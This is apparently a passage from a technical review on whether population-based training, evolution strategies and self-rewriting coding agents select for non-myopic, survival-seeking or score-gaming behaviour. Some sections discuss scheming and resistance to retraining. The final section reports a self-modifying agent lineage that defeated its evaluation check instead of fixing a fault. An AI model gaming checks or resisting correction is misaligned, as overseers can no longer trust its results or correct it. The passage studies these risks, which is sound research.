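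The second test uses supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict known answers. At each step, the model predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, both with mean zero. The variance of y₂ never changes, but y₁ depends on the state of the environment. In the hard state y₁ has variance σ², and in the easy state it is always zero. If the model's prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, the environment is in the easy state at the next step. Otherwise it is in the hard state.

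The best predictions for the current step are zero for both numbers. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected squared error now, and removes σ² from the error at the next step. Over many steps, the higher prediction therefore reduces the total error if σ² is greater than about 0.25. But gradient descent on the current error always pulls the prediction for y₂ back towards zero.

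As in the prisoner's dilemma, models trained by gradient descent alone passed, while large populations trained with PBT often failed. In principle, this extends the finding from agents that act for reward to models that only make predictions, as long as their predictions affect what they have to predict later. Repeating the test exactly would be difficult because the paper gives a learning rate of 0.001 in its description of the test, but reports with the results that all the runs started at random rates between 0.01 and 1.

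### Recommenders that change their audience

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a user, and types that are more loyal to the site are more likely to appear. The recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. The simulation then changes that user type in two ways:

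- Its loyalty changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article, so users who dislike what they see become less likely to return.
- Its interest in the topic of the top article rises slightly, whatever the article was.

The researchers trained twenty recommenders in parallel, each with its own simulated audience. The audiences were identical at first and then diverged. Every ten steps, PBT replaced the weights of the recommenders that had predicted clicks least accurately with copies of the weights of the most accurate ones. The learning rate stayed at 0.01, so any effect of PBT came from copying weights. The researchers ran 20 trials and used the same random seeds with and without PBT.

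PBT made the recommenders more accurate, and they improved sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user. These results held as long as the user types were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

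Accuracy alone might make a recommender change its audience faster, because users become more loyal when they see articles they like, and better recommenders find those articles sooner. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the amount of change at equal levels of accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, the recommenders trained with PBT caused less change than the others, and above it they caused more. Krueger and colleagues interpret this to mean that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive that PBT reveals.

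The comparison is suggestive, but it does not fully separate accuracy from change in the audience. A narrower audience is easier to predict, which raises accuracy, and higher accuracy can narrow the audience further. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the gain from cooperating comes only from the next step, so what the outer loop rewards is much clearer.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. With N learners and N environments, learner i is in environment (i + t) mod N at step t. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of copying, no learner revisits an environment before the next comparison.

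In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's reward then depends on the previous occupant's last move. Cooperating still lowers the agent's own reward by 1/2, but the benefit of 1 now goes to the next occupant, which is a competitor in the next round of copying. Copying therefore favours defection, just as gradient training does.

Context swapping reduced non-myopic behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, with some exceptions when populations were small and intervals were short. Ten agents with copying after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The paper does not explain these exceptions, though drift may have contributed.

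Context swapping failed in the recommender simulation. With PBT, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the audiences changed, and without PBT it mainly interfered with learning. Krueger and colleagues had doubted that the method would suit this task, because the audiences diverge, so a recommendation that works for one may not work for another.

The failure also makes it less clear what caused the extra change. With 20 recommenders and an interval of ten steps, no recommender met the same audience twice between comparisons, so reshaping an audience should have given a recommender no advantage in the next round of copying. If the audiences changed just as much, the cause may have been something other than selection for delayed payoff, such as the faster learning that PBT produced. The two simple tests are better evidence that copying selects for delayed payoff, because removing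 the delayed benefit in those tests removed most of the behaviour.

### Non-myopic behaviour without copying

An outer loop can make agents non-myopic without copying them. Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with a second use of REINFORCE, which adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over the whole interval. This also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step. Because the outer loop optimized reward over more steps than the inner loop, it could work without the correlation between moves that explains PBT's effect at an interval of one.

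Another experiment used no outer loop. The agent learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Here, the estimate was the average reward the action had earned, with no weight on rewards from later steps. The agent chose at random one time in ten.

If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that usually repeats its previous move gets a biased sample. Defection mostly follows defection and earns −1/2, while cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0. Cooperating therefore appears to earn more, even though the previous move is responsible for the higher reward.

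Ten of 30 such agents learned to cooperate most of the time, with estimates for both actions close to −0.07. The other 20 learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Cooperation persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. Each agent started with one artificial memory of being punished for defecting, and its first previous move was set to cooperation. Without this favourable start, every agent learned to defect. Context swapping prevented cooperation in all 30 runs.

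These agents behaved non-myopically without a population or copying, so non-myopic behaviour alone doesn't show a history of selection. The result also shows that the horizon a developer intends can differ from the one that training rewards. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, defines the "incentivized episode" as the period that the gradients in training actively pressure a model to optimise over. It cites the Q-learning experiment as a case where supposedly myopic training produced optimisation across episodes. With PBT, a developer would have to consider the pressure from copying as well as from gradients.

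### Two ways for an agent to become non-myopic

AI safety researchers distinguish outer from inner alignment failures, and non-myopic behaviour can be either. In an outer alignment failure, the training process rewards something its designers did not want. For example, if an outer loop copies agents for doing well across many episodes, a non-myopic agent is doing what the process selects for. In an inner alignment failure, the agent acquires aims that the training process does not reward. Gradient training without copying might, for example, produce an agent that cares about the future beyond its episode because such an agent is simpler or easier to find than one whose concern stops exactly when the episode ends.

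Gradient descent may not correct the second kind. If some part of the network controls how far ahead the agent looks, and looking beyond the episode wastes effort, training should gradually shorten the agent's horizon. But most reinforcement learning already requires an agent to plan within an episode, and the boundary between episodes may be unclear to an agent whose actions have lasting effects in the real world. An agent that plans across that boundary in its usual way may lose no reward, in which case training would not shorten its horizon.

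Removing the outer loop, or changing what it measures, can prevent non-myopic behaviour that copying has selected for, but not if gradient training produces the same behaviour by itself. Distinguishing the two cases requires training otherwise identical agents without copying, as Krueger and colleagues did.

### Does selection produce planners or habits?

Suppose 100 agents collect stamps, and gradient training rewards each one only for the stamps it collects that day. Every 50 days, an outer loop adds up each agent's total for the period and replaces the worst 50 agents with copies of the best 50. One agent gives up ten stamps on the first day to make contacts that bring in one extra stamp on each of the remaining 49 days. This lowers its reward by ten stamps on the first day but raises the total used by the outer loop by 39. A developer who tries several versions of a training run and keeps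 the best applies the same kind of selection, but more slowly and weakly.

The outer loop may not produce an agent that tries to maximise stamps over the long term, because selection only keeps behaviour that has brought in stamps before. The surviving agent might make contacts on the first day out of habit, with no estimate of how many stamps they will bring and no tendency to look for better methods.

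However, planning often beats habit when conditions change. If a dealer closes, an agent that can predict the consequences will go elsewhere at once, while one that relies on habit may keep returning until further training or selection changes it. An outer loop that compares agents across varied conditions should therefore come to favour planners. It can also start with agents that already plan. A chess program tuned by selection, for example, still searches through possible moves.

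However, an agent that plans does better than one that acts from habit only if its predictions are good enough and planning does not take too much time or computation. An agent that searches hard for the action with the highest predicted value will sometimes find one whose value it has badly overestimated. Which kind does better probably depends on the task.

Each agent in the prisoner's dilemma test had a single weight and no information about its previous move, so it could not represent or plan for a future reward. Copying changed how often the agents cooperated without making them plan ahead. The argument for planners applies to agents with far more capacity, which these experiments did not include.

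### From delayed payoff to survival

Training could produce an evolved interest in survival only if it selected for behaviour whose benefits come later. An agent that tampered with its score record to avoid deletion, for example, would be putting in effort now for a later benefit. Krueger and colleagues showed that copying can favour agents that make this kind of trade, even when gradient training discourages it.

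In these experiments, as in Capture the Flag, the agents could affect the copying only through their scores. Survival-seeking could spread by the same route only if the agents had some other way to stay in the population, and if its benefit outweighed the harm to their scores.

No one appears to have published a replication of these tests with large language models. The prisoner's dilemma test is harder to apply to a finished model than to the learning algorithm that produced it. The tester would have to explain the goal in words, and the model might then cooperate because it was trained on many discussions of the dilemma that recommend cooperation. A more informative experiment would train two groups of language models on the same myopic task, add copying in only one group, and measure whether that group gave up immediate reward more often to increase reward at a later step.

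## Do evolution strategies select agents or estimate a gradient?

Researchers have trained language models with billions of weights using an evolution strategy (ES), which scores many slightly altered copies of a model. In the version used on large networks, the program discards every copy after scoring it and uses the scores only to adjust the one original model. Despite the method's name, then, the copies don't compete to survive, unlike agents in population-based training (PBT). In genetic algorithms, the best individuals survive and multiply. ES and genetic algorithms are both forms of neuroevolution, which finds a network's weights or structure by variation and selection instead of by computed gradients.

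### What happens to the copies

The genetic algorithm that Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues introduced in 2017 selects agents. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used it to teach a simulated humanoid robot to walk. The population had 12,501 networks of about 167,000 weights each. In every generation, the program averaged each network's score over five attempts, kept the top 5%, and refilled the population with copies of the survivors, making small random changes to the copies' weights. Each survivor accounted for about 20 networks in the next generation, counting itself. The program used no gradient descent between generations, so all the improvement came from mutation and selection.

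NEAT, an older method that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, mutates the networks' structure as well as their weights. Many genetic algorithms also use crossover, which combines parts of two parents.

Evolution strategies began in the 1960s as a form of selection too, in which a program compared one parent with one altered offspring and kept the better of the two. Later versions replaced this comparison with a weighted sum over all the offspring, and Tim Salimans and colleagues applied a simplified version to large networks in 2017. In this section, "ES" refers to the versions that use a weighted sum.

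### The estimator, worked by hand

Let F(θ) be the score of a model with weights θ. The program makes N copies and adds random noise σε to the weights of each, where ε is drawn from a bell curve and σ sets the size of the noise. It then estimates the slope of the score as

g = (1/Nσ) Σ F(θ + σε) ε

and moves the model a small step in that direction, θ ← θ + αg. Many programs test each piece of noise twice, once added and once subtracted, which gives

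g = (1/N) Σ [F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε)] ε / 2σ.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ = 1, and its score is −θ². Adding and subtracting noise of 0.1 gives copies at 1.1 and 0.9, which score −1.21 and −0.81. The estimated slope is (−1.21 + 0.81)/0.2 = −2.0, which matches the true gradient, −2θ. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the model moves to 0.8, where it scores −0.64. A genetic algorithm would have kept the copy at 0.9 and bred from it. ES discards both copies and gives the new model a weight that neither had.

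According to *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Salimans and colleagues left out the factor of 1/2, which would make the estimate −4.0 here. The omission changes only the step's length, which α can correct.

The first formula uses each copy's raw score, while the usual numerical way of finding a slope subtracts the value at the original point from the value at each altered point. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) gives a short proof that the two estimates converge as the number of copies grows. Subtracting the original model's score from every copy's score changes the estimate only by that score times the average noise, which shrinks to zero with more copies.

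### What ES rewards beyond the score

ES does not climb the score of the model itself. It climbs the average score of the cloud of altered copies around the model,

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)] ≈ F(θ) + (σ²/2) tr H(θ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives, and its trace, tr H, is the sum of the curvature along every weight. Curvature is negative at a peak, and more negative at a sharper one. Suppose one peak scores 1.0 with a total curvature of −1,000, and another scores 0.9 with a total of −10. With σ = 0.02, copies around the sharp peak average 0.8 and copies around the flat one average 0.898, so ES favors the flat peak even though the model there scores lower.

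Lehman and colleagues built small artificial landscapes to show the effect. One was a hill with a crater at the top, where the score dropped to zero. With wide noise, ES placed the model in the middle of the crater, because most of its copies landed on the high ground around it. With very narrow noise, ES stopped at the crater's edge, as ordinary gradient climbing did.

They then tested whether the same thing happens in real training. They took ten walking networks from each of three methods (ES, the genetic algorithm, and TRPO, a standard form of gradient-based reinforcement learning), all with scores of about 6,000. They made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each network and compared the copies' median score with the original's. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others. The genetic algorithm's networks were the least robust, even when the alterations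 were the same size as the mutations used in their training.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the preference for flat regions disappears if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights, d, grows. The ES update then converges to the ordinary gradient. This holds for a broad class of scores, including some with sudden jumps. The theorem covers the limit of large networks and doesn't give how small σ must be for a particular model.

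### Why robustness to noise is not resistance to retraining

A preference for weights that keep working under random noise isn't necessarily a first step towards self-preservation, because such weights don't necessarily resist retraining, which changes a network very differently. In the walking networks, noise with σ = 0.02 moved the weights by a total distance of about 8, but this was spread over 167,000 directions, with only about 0.02 along any single one. A developer who retrains a network computes the one direction that changes its behaviour most and keeps moving the weights that way. A network's behaviour can change little on average under random noise and still change sharply in that direction. The cloud's average also measures only how well the old behaviour holds up on the old task, not the slope of whatever new score the developer chooses.

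Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, suggest that models trained by ES may be less easily compromised by later training for other purposes. They did not test this, but it is plausible for accidental damage from training that isn't aimed at the old behaviour. Even then, the robustness would be a passive property of the weights, requiring no action by the model to protect itself.

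Some evolutionary algorithms let individuals inherit their own mutation rate so that the rate can adapt during the search. Selection can then favour something closer to resistance. Lehman and colleagues point out that an individual can become robust trivially, by carrying a mutation rate near zero. ES with fixed noise avoids this problem because the developer sets σ. PBT does not entirely avoid it, because it can spread low learning rates, which reduce how much training changes a lineage.

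### When mutation amounts to gradient descent

Even a method that keeps winners and rejects losers can behave like gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a very simple kind of neuroevolution that uses a single network. The program adds a small random change to every weight. If the error U falls, it keeps the change. If the error rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise goes back, where β controls how strict it is. When the mutations are very small, the weights x follow

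dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x) + random noise.

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise. If the program rejects every change that raises the error, the average step still follows the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

Simulations agreed with the proof. The team trained a network of 7,489 weights to reproduce a sine curve, 100 times by mutation and once by gradient descent. The individual mutation runs fluctuated, but averaging their weights gave essentially the same network as gradient descent.

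The proof requires small mutations, because the derivation ignores the higher-order effects of large ones. In the simulations, evolution no longer matched gradient descent when mutations were large, although it could still learn with fairly large ones. The proof also requires that the error depend only on the network's weights. In the prisoner's dilemma test of Krueger and colleagues, an agent's reward also depended on its own previous move, so the proof does not show that mutation and gradient descent would agree there.

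Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, such as populations that exchange information or networks that change their structure, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. The proof also does not cover crossover, since a child that combines two very different parents may be far from both. Another limitation is that the average of a handful of runs may be far from the gradient's path.

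Copying the best runs over the others also breaks the match with gradient descent. If the average error of many runs equals that of gradient descent, some runs must be doing better by luck. A genetic algorithm can find and copy these runs, which moves its population away from the average path. Whitelam and colleagues take this as a sign that such algorithms could compete with gradient descent.

### Fine-tuning language models

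Qiu and colleagues used ES with a population of 30 to fine-tune (train further for a particular task) seven models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks of a few million weights at most. Until recently, most researchers assumed that ES could not handle models as large as language models, because random noise in billions of weights would almost never point in a useful direction.

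Their main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared ES, which tries different sets of weights, with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods that try different answers from one model. On average, ES raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with ES but never passed 0.5% with the other methods. They used the same ES settings throughout but tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model.

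A second experiment bears on whether agents learn to cheat their score. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-weight model only for giving answers as short as a reference answer, without checking that they were correct. With GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for departing from its original behaviour. With ES, it reached similar rewards without the penalty and never produced such strings. The researchers suggest that this is because ES requires the whole cloud to score well, and a trick that works for one precise set of weights usually fails for its neighbours.

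The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, one simple task and four runs for each setting. The explanation also covers only cheating that fails when the weights change slightly. If a way of cheating still worked after such changes, it would raise the average score across the cloud of perturbed weights, and ES would favour it over a lower-scoring solution that didn't cheat.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison between ES and GRPO on two smaller models and four tasks, including Countdown. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight cases. They describe the gaps as three to four points, which fits most of them, but on Countdown the Llama model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with ES. Their results seem to differ from those of Qiu and colleagues mostly in how well GRPO worked. For the same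 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown, Qiu and colleagues reported at most 14.8% with GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues reported 56.4%.

Abdi and colleagues also found that ES damaged abilities that the models already had. While training one model on Countdown, they tested it on HellaSwag, an older, unrelated benchmark. Its Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, eventually by about 10%, while GRPO left it stable. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times further from their starting point than GRPO had. Qiu and colleagues had found that ES changed a model's behaviour less than GRPO did, but they measured this on prompts like those used in training, where damage to unrelated abilities might not show.

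Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a method that makes much larger populations practical. It builds the noise for each block of weights from two short lists of numbers instead of drawing every number separately, which made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights. They used it to train a small language model from scratch with 1,048,576 copies per step. The model predicted text slightly better than a gradient-trained model of a different design, at 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours to train. In fine-tuning, EGGROLL raised a 14-billion-weight model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%.

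This population is large but contains no lineages. The program doesn't store the copies' noise because it can regenerate that noise from a random seed, and the machines that test the copies send each other only the scores. A follow-up paper, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026), showed that on any quadratic score, such as −θ² in the worked example, the method's expected update is exactly the gradient, however large the noise.

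### Improvement without a better copy

Thirty copies are far too few to estimate a gradient accurately in billions of dimensions, but ES can improve a language model without relying on a few copies that happen to be better than the original. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that a model can keep improving even when all of its copies are worse than it is. If ES did depend on moving towards better copies, it would be much more like selection.

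The one-weight example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model has reached θ = 0.03, where it scores −0.0009. Adding and subtracting noise of 0.1 produces copies at 0.13 and −0.07, which score −0.0169 and −0.0049, both worse than the model. The difference between their scores still gives the exact slope, −0.06, and with α = 0.1 the model moves to 0.024 and improves. A genetic algorithm with the same two offspring would either keep the parent and make no progress or accept the copy at −0.07 and get worse.

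Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 copies per step. Early in training, many copies beat the model. Partway through, the share of copies that beat it fell to nearly zero and stayed there, while the model kept improving. The same happened with another language model and with a small image classifier.

With less noise, some copies did beat the model, but training progressed much more slowly. They also tried replacing the weighted average with the single best copy's noise, shrunk to the length of an ordinary ES step. This improved the model, but clearly less than standard ES did, so moving towards the best copy explains at most some of the progress.

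*Hyper-ES* raises a different objection to the method. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that in a model with billions of weights, nearly all random noise is close to perpendicular to the useful direction, so the updates add up largely to a random walk. The analysis by Dailey and colleagues supports the geometry. In their simplified model, the useful part of each step has length α and the perpendicular part has length

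α √((d − 1)/N).

For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the part of each step perpendicular to the slope is about 15,000 times longer than the part along it. If the slope keeps its direction over many steps, the useful parts add up while the random parts partly cancel. After 500 steps, the ratio falls to about 700. The model can so improve steadily even though most of its movement is unrelated to the task, which may be why Abdi and colleagues saw so much drift and forgetting.

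This drift is the ES counterpart of hitchhiking in PBT, but each ES step mixes a little noise from every copy, while PBT passes on one agent's unrelated traits intact.

### Which variants select among agents?

| Method | What the next round starts from | Selection among agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithms, including NEAT | Varied copies of the best individuals | Yes |
| One network, mutated and then kept or rejected | The winner of a contest between parent and mutant | Yes, in a minimal form |
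| ES that follows only the best copy | The model, moved towards that copy | Partly |
| Standard ES | The model, moved by a weighted average of all the copies | No |

The case for counting standard ES as selection is stronger than it first appears. Qiu and colleagues weight each copy by how far its score is above or below the average, divided by the spread of the scores, so the update is proportional to the covariance between the copies' scores and their noise. The selection term in the Price equation is also a covariance. In both cases, whatever correlates with success becomes more common or more pronounced.

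In evolution strategies, a copy of the model has no successors of its own. Every copy in the next round starts from the same blended parameters, so no line of descent can outgrow another. A copy that scores below average also gets a negative weight in the blend, which moves the model away from that copy's noise. An organism can at worst leave no offspring, which does not make the next generation less like it than if it had never lived.

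In ES, the program deletes every copy, including the best one, so a disposition can't spread by helping a copy avoid deletion unless the copy can interfere with the program itself. A tendency towards self-preservation can still grow if it raises the score, but this is equally true of a single model trained by gradient descent.

ES can nevertheless reward delayed payoffs that myopic gradient training ignores, because it scores each copy on a whole attempt. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma of Krueger and colleagues, ES would push agents towards cooperation if it scored each copy on its average reward over many steps. Payoffs after the program records the score don't count, unless a copy changes its environment in a way that affects the copies tested later.

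The mutated single network, by contrast, meets the conditions for selection. The winner of each contest stays and produces the next mutant, so there is variation, heredity and differential reproduction. Yet with small mutations and a fixed error function, the result is on average the same as that of gradient descent. Meeting the conditions for selection is therefore not enough to create pressures that gradient descent lacks. In the PBT experiments, the new pressure came from comparing agents on rewards that their own earlier behaviour had affected. A developer could add the same pressure to ES by running several ES models side by side and periodically replacing the others with copies of the best.

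## What is selected in populations of agents that rewrite their own code?

Several research groups have built populations of coding agents that edit their own programs while the language model inside them stays the same. A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, often called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, lets it open and change files, and determines how its answers are used. The agents in such a population differ only in their scaffolds, so selection can act only on differences between scaffolds.

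*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with one simple agent and ran 80 rounds in which that agent or a descendant wrote a new version of itself. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a practical AI system, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. Their agents rewrite their own code, whereas Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves programs that solve other problems.

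### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats five steps:

1. Choose a parent. The program draws an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children.
2. Find a weakness. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. Rewrite. The parent makes the proposed change to a copy of its own code, and the edited copy becomes the child.
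4. Test. The program gives the child ten coding tasks. Children that can still edit code get more, up to 200 for the strongest.
5. Archive. If the child runs and can still edit code, the program adds it to the archive, whatever its score. Otherwise the program discards it.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

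An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047, so the program is about ten times as likely to choose the first. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost level.

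### What the archive contributed

The best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. A similar run on Polyglot raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Its agents had learned to view selected lines of a file, to replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

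Later systems have far surpassed these scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, reached 93.3% on Polyglot with a newer language model. Their starting agent solved 50.8% before any evolution, so much of the difference comes from the model. The 2025 comparison runs are still informative, because they show what each part of the method added:

| Version | How it makes the next agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
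|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | An agent drawn from the archive rewrites itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The highest-scoring agent rewrites itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | The original agent rewrites an agent drawn from the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The latest working agent rewrites itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive replaces each parent with its first working child, even if the child is worse, and it hardly improved. The best SWE-bench agent also had two ancestors that scored below their parents. PBT would probably have overwritten them. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. It is therefore uncertain how much of the ten-point gap between the full and greedy versions on SWE-bench is due to chance.

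### What a child inherits

A child inherits its parent's scaffold, including prompts, tools and workflow, except for whatever the parent changed. Every agent runs the same language model, so the model is not inherited.

A language model may already have some tendency to protect itself, perhaps from its training on human writing. Selection among these agents can't strengthen that tendency in the model, because it doesn't vary between agents and so has zero covariance with their number of offspring. A scaffold could still bring it out, for example through a prompt to guard its files. Such a prompt would be heritable, but a human could read it in the archive's record of code changes much more easily than they could identify a disposition stored in a network's weights.

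Much of what evolved on SWE-bench did not depend on the original model. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19.0% of the tasks with the first scaffold and 59.5% with the best. The evidence from Polyglot is weaker, because the best scaffold raised the scores of two other models by little more than one percentage point each. The paper presents both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise.

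PBT changes hyperparameters at random, while a parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change meant to correct a particular weakness. Children there can therefore be better than their parents on average, which would raise the population's score even if the program chose parents at random. In the Price equation, this improvement belongs to the transmission term.

An agent that writes its child's code can also influence its descendants in ways that agents in PBT cannot. In principle, a parent could add something unrelated to the score, such as an instruction to preserve its lineage. Zhang and colleagues monitored the changes and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. They also kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents outside the code the agents could edit.

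### Fitness when the archive keeps everyone

On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, and the program discarded the rest. It never deleted an agent from the archive. Each archived agent kept some chance of becoming a parent unless it solved every task it was given.

In the population equation from the first section, l(x), the chance of surviving to age x, is always 1 for an archived agent. Only m(x), the number of offspring at each age, can differ between agents. Selection still occurs, but a tendency to resist deletion brings no advantage because the program doesn't delete archived agents.

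Fitness here means the number of working children, and the rule makes an agent less likely to have another child each time it has one. A lineage can still grow because its new members start with no children. Suppose an agent solves half its tasks and has three working children that do equally well. Its own weight falls from 0.5 to 0.125, but the family's combined weight rises to 0.125 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.625. In the SWE-bench run, many later improvements came from descendants of a single agent.

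The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive selects for the ability to reproduce, because an agent that can't edit code can't have children and the program discards it. A PBT agent doesn't need this ability, since the program copies it. Working agents made up a larger share of offspring in the full system than in the versions with a fixed editor or no archive, where the share was 32.5% in both cases. An agent also needs a working editor to solve the tasks, so selection for reproduction and selection for the score mostly favour the same traits.

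Zhang and colleagues mention that a future version could keep only the most interesting agents. Survival would then affect fitness again, and which agents survived would depend on how the program measured interest.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that an agent that codes well will also produce good descendants. But in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement, so they value each agent by how well its descendants perform. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and his concept of a clade, which is an ancestor and all its descendants.

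Liu and colleagues, who use the same method for choosing parents, give the formulas. For each agent, the program counts the tasks solved (S) and failed (F) by the agent and all its descendants. It then draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F)),

and the agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. The distribution's mean is (1 + S)/(2 + S + F), close to the clade's success rate, and it narrows as results accumulate. The number κ controls how much the draws vary. Between new agents, the program tests existing ones on one more task at a time, favouring those that have done well.

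For example, suppose agent A has solved 30 of 50 tasks and its descendants have solved 30 of 100, while agent B has solved 20 of 50 and its descendants have solved 65 of 100. If A and B have equal numbers of working children, the Darwin Gödel Machine is 2.7 times as likely to choose A. Under the Huxley-Gödel rule with κ = 1, the random draws for A and B have means of 40% and 57%, and B's draw is nearly always higher.

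This measure is closer to biological fitness because an agent benefits from founding a successful lineage. It differs in using the descendants' success rate rather than their number, so an agent with three excellent descendants can outrank one with a hundred mediocre ones. The closest parallel is dairy breeding, where breeders judge a bull by how much milk his daughters give. In both cases, humans choose what to measure.

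Descendant-based scoring can also reward benefits that arrive too late for PBT. If a change lowers an agent's own score but helps its descendants, the Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps the agent and can later count the descendants' results toward its score. But the agent must first be chosen as a parent, and until it has descendants, the program can score it only on its own results. Only solved coding tasks count as a delayed benefit, so the longer horizon doesn't by itself favour a lineage that merely persists.

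According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. The working system only has an estimate, based on the descendants produced so far. It scored 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 50.0%, but the systems used different models and sets of tasks, so the scores can't be used to determine how much the new measure helped.

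### Successors that change how agents reproduce

Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine keeps descendant-based selection but changes how agents write their children. A parent can compare its attempts at two tasks to find a shared weakness, or an agent that failed a task can study how an agent from another lineage approached it. The failing agent then works out what the other did differently and writes its own version, rather than splicing their code together.

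A useful method can therefore pass between lineages by imitation. This should reduce hitchhiking, since the learner does not have to copy the unrelated parts of the other agent's code. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that a model with 35 billion weights solved 78.3% of the same 60 SWE-bench tasks with this system.

Other successors give agents more influence over the breeding process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues wrote the procedure that turns a failure into a proposed change, and the agents could not alter it. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version whose agents can rewrite that procedure too. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves reviewer agents together with coding agents, and the reviewers' judgements give an additional signal of which coding agents are promising before the full benchmark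 test.

### Score-seeking without survival-seeking

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on avoiding a known fault. One lineage reached a perfect score by defeating the check instead of fixing the fault. This is evidence that agents that rewrite their code can exploit a weakness in their evaluation, but not that these agents were trying to survive.

Each rewrite was meant to improve the agent's results, and cheating did that directly. The child didn't need a high score to stay in the archive, because the program keeps any working agent. Under the parent-selection rule in the main experiments, a perfect score would have stopped the agent from having more children, so leaving one task unsolved would have been better for producing descendants.

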